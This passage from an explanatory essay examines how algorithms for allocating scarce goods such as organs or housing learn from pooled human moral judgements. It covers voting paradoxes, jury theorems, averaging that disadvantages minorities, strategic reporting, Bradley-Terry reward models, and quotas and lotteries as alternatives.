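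To measure differences between runs, they used Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one run ranks the households P, Q, R, S and the next ranks them Q, P, R, S, five of the six pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A model that picked a random order at the start of each run and kept to it would never produce a cycle, but its rankings from different runs would match only by chance. In the tests, Llama always had the best ζ and Qwen the best τ, with DeepSeek often between them. An agency that checked only for cycles would therefore choose Llama, although Qwen's rankings were more repeatable.

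Neither measure shows whether a ranking is fair. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a perfectly consistent bias would pass both tests. Not every cycle is a mistake, either, since a person who followed the threshold rule described earlier exactly still produced one. But an agency can calculate ζ from comparisons it has already collected and measure τ by running the program again, so it has little excuse for not checking both before it ranks real people.

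### When advice changes people's answers

Every method that learns from human judgements assumes that those judgements are people's own. An LLM that advises people could make this less true by changing the judgements that later models learn from.

Suppose 60% of people would give a kidney to the younger of two patients, and a model trained on their answers always recommends that patient. If a quarter of the other 40% follow the advice, a new survey will find 70% in favour of the younger patient. If a quarter of the remaining 30% then do the same, the figure will rise to 77.5%. This hypothetical example shows how disagreement could shrink without anyone hearing a new argument.

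The closest evidence comes from a 2022 experiment by Kube and others, which Pokharel and colleagues describe and partly repeat with LLMs. In the original, 458 online workers each judged ten pairs of homeless households and chose which household in each pair should get transitional housing. Some saw only basic facts about the households. Others also saw a computer's prediction of each household's risk of becoming homeless again within two years, rated low, medium or high.

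Some participants tended to favour higher-risk households, and others favoured lower-risk households, which were more likely to do well. Seeing the predictions moved undecided participants towards the lower-risk households. It also strengthened the other participants' existing tendencies, so the two groups moved further apart. The invented example above therefore shows only one possible effect of advice.

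Kube's participants saw predictions of a household's risk of becoming homeless again. That risk is a relevant fact, and people who change their minds after learning it may be closer to what they would endorse on reflection, so the experiment doesn't show that the predictions corrupted anyone's judgement. But people can follow a recommendation such as "give it to Household 2" without learning anything about either household. The experiment didn't include recommendations from a chatbot, so it can't show how strongly they would have influenced participants.

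There is reason to expect LLMs to have some influence on people's moral choices. Pokharel and colleagues cite research in which people rated an LLM's moral expertise at least as highly as a professional ethicist's. Dickerson and colleagues warn that models which rarely express doubt may push users who would otherwise hesitate towards a firm choice, though they didn't test this. If they are right, choosing to flip a coin would be among the first answers to disappear from later surveys.

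Researchers could measure the effect of a recommendation by asking people to choose before and after seeing it, and comparing them with people who choose twice without one. They should train models only on the answers people give before any advice. It is harder to guarantee that answers are unadvised in an online survey, where participants can secretly ask a chatbot.

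## The case for and against trusting pooled human judgement

The kidney exchange program, the Pittsburgh food tool and the American lung score all used the combined judgement of many people. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three reasons designers might want this. They may prefer not to choose a moral theory themselves, think people should have a say in decisions that affect them, or expect a crowd to judge better than one person.

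### No agreed theory, and a claim to be heard

Ethicists still disagree about whether Ana's extra years of life outweigh Ben's longer wait, so a designer who programs one theory imposes it on everyone who rejects it. Learning from the public seems to avoid this, but Baum replies that the designer must still decide whose views to include, how to measure them and how to combine them. The public can't settle these questions, because someone must first decide who gets to vote on them. American women, for example, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

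Designers can't stay neutral, but they can limit how much of their own view they impose. Choosing between two ways of counting votes imposes far less than writing "most years of life wins" into the program. Baum accepts that pooling judgements can reduce how much designers impose, but he thinks this is only a weak reason for pooling.

The argument that people should have a say doesn't depend on how well they judge. Baum quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". But many of the people affected can't take part. A child who will need a liver in ten years can't answer a survey today, and about a quarter of the world's population is under 15. In Pittsburgh, the people who ate the donated food had no votes. Others can speak for people who can't take part, but then the designer chooses who speaks for them.

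A right to be heard also doesn't determine how much influence each answer should have. OPTN asked patients and hospital staff about the lung score, then set most of the exact weights itself. This argument is therefore a good reason to consult people, but not to adopt any particular formula.

### When errors cancel, and when they don't

The Condorcet jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, gives a mathematical basis for the argument that crowds judge better than individuals. It applies when one of two answers is correct and each voter has the same chance of choosing it, independently of the others. If that chance is above 50%, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows.

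If three voters are each right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. The same calculation for larger groups gives these results.

| Each voter is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 65% | 75% | 98% |
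| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 25% | 2% |

If voters are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the result worse.

A shared bias also weakens the result, even if voters are usually right. Suppose that in four cases out of five, each voter is right 70% of the time. In the fifth, they are all misled in the same direction, perhaps by a photograph that makes a patient look healthier than she is, and each is right only 20% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2). But a majority of 101 voters, or of a million, will almost always be right in the ordinary cases and wrong in the misleading ones, so it is right about 80% of the time. If each voter were right 60% of the time in every case and their errors were independent, a majority of 101 would be right about 98% of the time.

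In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a fundamental tension between assuming that voters are competent and assuming that they are independent. In their example, voters are competent across all the cases together, but they tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Within the misleading cases, their errors are independent, but the voters are usually wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that huge groups appear infallible only because of unjustified assumptions, though they accept that larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones.

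The Moral Machine's millions of decisions protect well against random errors but not against a bias that most players share. If a drawing of an executive influences most people in the same way, a larger sample only makes the bias look like a more reliable finding.

### Whether moral questions have right answers

The theorem also assumes that one of the answers is objectively correct. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that this makes crowds a poor guide to morality. It cites a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. A moral judgement can't be checked the way that guess could, by weighing the ox. The paper's counterexample is prejudice against Roma people, which a majority holds in some parts of Europe. A model trained on that majority's judgements could learn the prejudice.

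Some philosophers would say that moral questions have correct answers. But Condorcet's jury theorem helps only if people find those answers more than half the time, and nobody knows how to measure that. A hospital can learn within five years whether its staff predicted a patient's survival correctly, but it has no similar way to check a judgement that one patient deserved a kidney more than another.

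Baum points out that the argument also conflicts with the wish to avoid choosing a moral theory. Anyone who claims that crowds reach better moral results needs a standard for "better". Using the crowd's own view as the standard makes the argument circular, and using any other standard requires the designer to choose a moral view.

A more modest standard is what each person would endorse after some thought. By that standard, a hasty answer is an error even if there are no moral facts. Pooling should cancel many of the random changes that Boerstler and colleagues found in people's answers, but it would not remove a prejudice that people still hold after thinking it over.

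The Roma example is a strong reason to limit what a majority can decide, but a weaker reason to hand decisions to a small group, because small groups have prejudices too. The seven-member Seattle dialysis committee, for example, faced criticism for favouring churchgoers.

### One public, several answers

Baum's main objection is that society has no single combined moral view for an algorithm to find. The view it finds depends partly on how researchers measure what people think. Earlier sections described how a coin-flip option or a second interview can change people's answers. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The measured discount rate, the yearly rate at which future benefits lose value, ranged from −6% to infinity.

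This variation in discount rates would matter a great deal for a liver score that counted whole lifetimes. At a rate of 5%, a year of life gained 20 years from now counts for 0.38 of a year today. At −6% it counts for about 3.4 years, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Baum says that some of the variation reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but that much of it seems to come from the method of measurement.

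The rule for combining answers also matters, even when nobody disputes what the answers are. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters that could equally be about three patients.

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

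With the same votes, patient A, B or C can get the kidney, depending on the voting rule. The Borda count gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff removes C, who has the fewest first places, and passes those six votes to each voter's next choice. A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the patients two at a time. Voters prefer A to B by 12 to 11, B to C by 13 to 10 and C to A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the method drops the narrowest, A over B, and B wins.

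No better rule would remove the problem entirely. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow studied rules that combine any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one shared ranking. He required two properties that seem modest. If everyone prefers A to B, the shared ranking should put A above B, and the order of A and B should depend only on how each person ranks those two against each other. Arrow proved that the only rules with both properties copy one person's ranking and ignore everyone else's.

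These results don't make every pooled judgement arbitrary. The 23 voters are almost evenly divided, but people in the kidney survey nearly always chose the top profile, so any sensible rule would put it first. Designers can apply several rules to the same answers and publish the cases where the winners differ. Baum also accepts that rules written without public input raise similar questions. The designers of a program that maximises years of life must decide whether to count the years of people who will join the waiting list later.

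### What averaging does to a minority

Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of all their voters. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton examined how much of a compromise this averaging is. They imagined two groups, each with members who agree with one another, and calculated how often the averaged weights produce the smaller group's preferred choice when the groups disagree.

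Suppose 70% of people care only about years of life gained and 30% care only about waiting time, with both attributes on comparable scales. Averaging their weights gives 0.7 for years gained and 0.3 for waiting time. The groups disagree when one patient would gain more years and the other has waited longer. The minority's choice wins only if the lead in waiting time is more than 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, times the lead in years gained. If all combinations of differences are equally likely, this happens in 26% of disputes, a little less than the minority's 30% share.

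The shortfall grows as the groups' priorities diverge. The first row below is for groups whose priorities overlap, the second is the example above, and the last two are for groups that want opposite things on at least one attribute.

| Pairs on which the groups agree | Disputes that a 30% minority wins |
|---|---|
| 67% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 33% | 21% |
| 17% | 13% |

A minority therefore has the least influence when it has most to disagree about.

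It can do much worse if people answer strategically. In the example, the majority could pretend to believe that waiting should count against a patient, and report weights of 0.90 for years gained and −0.43 for waiting. Averaged with the minority's honest answers, the weight on waiting is 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, which is zero. The rule then depends only on years gained, as the majority wanted, and the minority cannot do better by changing its answers. Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority wins every dispute whenever there is a stable outcome like this, where neither group can gain by answering differently. If the groups are similar in size and have nearly opposite views, there may be no stable outcome, and each group always has a reason to change its answers again.

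The anonymous online workers who took the kidney survey had no reason to lie to influence the result. Hospitals or patient groups would have a reason if their answers set the weights for a real organ list. People can also influence a result without lying. Baum, in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that they could even try to change who makes up the society whose values are counted.

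Using the median instead of the mean gives people less reason to exaggerate. Conitzer and colleagues describe three people who rate an option out of 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third person reports 0, the mean falls from 5 to 4 but the median stays at 6. However, the median does not necessarily protect minorities. Feffer and colleagues found that, for two groups with several attributes, taking the median of each weight settles every dispute in the majority's favour even when everyone is honest.

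### A majority for each reason and against the conclusion

People can also vote on the reasons for a decision. Suppose a hospital moves a patient to the top of the liver list only if she would probably die within weeks without a transplant and would probably live for at least five years with one. Three doctors consider a patient's case.

| | Would die within weeks | Would live five years | Move her to the top |
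|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Doctor 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Doctor 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each doctor's judgements are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The patient therefore moves up if the doctors vote on the conditions, but not if they vote on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, adapt this structure from an example about judges in a breach-of-contract case. With three conditions, a majority can accept each one even though everyone rejects the conclusion. This happens, for example, when each of three people doubts a different condition.

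List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond simple majority voting. No general method of combining individual judgements can meet a few undemanding conditions and always produce consistent group judgements. To stay consistent, a group must sometimes overrule a majority, either on the conclusion or on one of the reasons for it.

People who design the surveys behind allocation rules already make this choice, usually without discussing it. The lung exercise started from reasons, while the kidney surveys started from conclusions about patients. Starting from reasons helps when a patient can appeal, because the hospital can explain its decision without contradicting it. But it can produce a ranking that nobody chose, as the composite score in the first section did. Before adopting a ranking, designers should show it to the people whose stated priorities produced it.

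### The voting rule inside a fitted model

The Pittsburgh researchers chose the Borda count openly, but many other projects fit one model to everybody's answers without mentioning a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that this usually amounts to a Borda count. They studied the method companies use to train chatbots, in which people compare pairs of answers and a Bradley-Terry model turns the comparisons into scores. If people's preferences differ and the pairs are sampled evenly, the scores rank the options by how often each one wins, which is the Borda order.

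A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the preferences of the five voters in the first section would therefore rank Ben first, as the Borda count did, but it would rank Ana first if the survey left out Carol. The kidney exchange scores likewise rank the eight profiles by how often people chose them, so the researchers' choice of profiles can affect the ranking. Conitzer and colleagues add that the Borda count is particularly sensitive to near-copies of an option, which are common among chatbot answers.

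Counting wins also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback whether to mention a grant for poorer students. Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose one point of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten. Mentioning the grant brings an average benefit of 1.2 points (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of the feedback is against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. More feedback of the same kind wouldn't help. The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

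The researchers don't conclude that strong preferences should always win. They warn that favouring the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous, and people would also have a reason to exaggerate. They instead propose a model that estimates a range of values for each option, so that designers can see where people may disagree. They tested it on chatbot data in which some people had judged how helpful the answers were and others how harmless. In one version, the information the model had about the answers explained 89% of the variation in value for helpfulness only and 77% for harmlessness only, but 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The drop showed that the mixed data contained two standards, although the researchers hadn't given the model that information.

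A more recent paper by Kevin Baum (not the Baum discussed above) and Slavkovik, *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguishes moral aggregation, which combines values, from social aggregation, which combines different people's views. A single score can also hide this difference, because weights of 0.7 for years gained and 0.3 for waiting could come from a public in which everyone balances the two that way, or from the divided public in the earlier example. The first public would be content with every decision, but in the second, 30% of people would lose about three disputes out of four.

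*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research on when such training methods provably violate standards that people expect of a fair voting rule. It recommends handling disagreement openly. For an allocation rule, that would mean publishing how widely the answers varied as well as the average weights.

### Barring attributes and correcting judgements

The simplest protection against a prejudiced majority is to decide in advance which characteristics it may not consider. Germany's ethics commission ruled out considering age and sex in car crashes, and Freedman and colleagues left race out of the kidney patients' descriptions. Such exclusions have to be justified by something outside the survey, such as a law or a principle of equal treatment, so the resulting algorithm doesn't fully follow public opinion.

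Barring an attribute from the score also excludes only the attribute itself. The VI-SPDAT, for example, put Black clients at a disadvantage without asking about race. Designers should therefore keep barred attributes out of the score but still collect them to check the results, as the researchers in Los Angeles did.

A more ambitious remedy is to estimate what people would have said if they had known the facts and been free of bias. In *Moral AI*, Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, three of the researchers behind the kidney exchange study, support correcting for ignorance and bias. Some corrections are easy to defend. If people pass over a heavy drinker because they wrongly think the new kidney will fail, researchers can show them the true survival figures and ask again. If a patient's race affects their choices, researchers can leave it out of the description.

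The difficulty begins when a computer makes the correction without asking the person. Conitzer and colleagues question whether a person's "true" values correspond to anything real, and ask whether designers could misuse such corrections to remove inconvenient answers. Baum doubts that idealised views are always better. He gives the example of the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children. Baum thinks most people's unexamined view is better.

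A reasonable test is to show people the correction and see whether they accept it, much as participants in Pittsburgh chose which model should vote for them. This is slow and would not expose a bias the person is happy to keep, but it leaves the final judgement with the person whose values the model is meant to represent.

### Panels for values and experts for facts

A deliberating panel gives people time to learn the facts and hear from those they might overlook. The pandemic triage discussions in the first section show that this can change people's first answers. Conitzer and colleagues point to research on choosing citizens' assemblies that represent a whole population, and Feffer and colleagues cite arguments that discussion combined with voting produces better results than voting alone.

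Baum is less confident, because groups can suffer from groupthink and favour their own members. Discussion also weakens the independence that the jury theorem requires. If one persuasive speaker convinces 100 others, the panel is little more likely to be right than that speaker alone. Organisers could reduce this risk by running several separate panels and asking members to vote privately before and after the discussion. Agreement between separate panels would be stronger evidence than a large majority within one panel.

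Panels also need facts, and a common suggestion is that experts should supply them and the public should decide on values. The jury theorem supports part of this division, because predictions about survival have correct answers and researchers can measure how often experts get them right. Asking 1,000 members of the public how long a liver patient will live makes little sense if most of them have no idea.

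But the division is harder to maintain than it sounds, because choices that seem technical can affect who receives help. The five-year limit in the British liver score affected who got livers, and Allegheny County's choice of which harms to predict affected who got housing. The public or its representatives should therefore help decide what experts predict and over what period, and should see how the alternatives would change who receives help.

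### Quotas and lotteries in place of one score

Most of the problems with averaging come from having to reduce every value to one number. The economists Pathak, Sönmez, Ünver and Yenmez instead propose dividing the supply into separate quotas, each with its own order of priority. One quota might go to the patients who would benefit most and another to a group that would otherwise get too little.

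Suppose a hospital has four courses of a drug. It makes two available to all patients and reserves two for patients from poor districts, in both cases giving priority to those who would benefit most.

| Patient | Expected benefit | Poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Kofi | 90 | No |
| Lena | 85 | Yes |
| Marco | 80 | No |
| Nadia | 70 | Yes |
| Omar | 60 | No |
| Petra | 50 | Yes |

If the hospital fills the reserved places first, they go to Lena and Nadia, and the open places go to Kofi and Marco. These four patients would benefit most, so the quota changes nothing. If it fills the open places first, they go to Kofi and Lena, and the reserved places go to Nadia and Petra. Petra now gets the drug instead of Marco, although the quota is the same size. A hospital that announces only "half for poor districts" hasn't said which places it will fill first, and that order can determine who is treated.

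Somebody must still compare values to set the size and order of quotas. But people may find it easier to discuss how many courses to reserve than how many points a poor district deserves. A quota also guarantees a result, whereas the effect of extra points depends on who else is on the list. The public can also see that, in the second version, the hospital gives up 30 points of expected benefit by treating Petra instead of Marco, and can decide whether that is acceptable.

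A lottery can split influence between values in the same way. For each kidney, a computer could pick the rule at random, with a 70% chance of ranking patients by years gained and a 30% chance of ranking them by waiting time. The minority in the earlier example would then win 30% of disputes on average, compared with 26% under honest averaging and none under strategic voting. Feffer and colleagues discuss a version that picks one person at random and follows that person's view. Nobody gains by lying, because anyone's answers might be the ones used.

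They also report the usual objection that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. The objection is strongest for a single major decision. Over thousands of kidney allocations, chance evens out between the two rules. But any prejudiced view would also determine its share of the decisions, as with Freedman's randomly drawn weights, unless designers excluded it beforehand.
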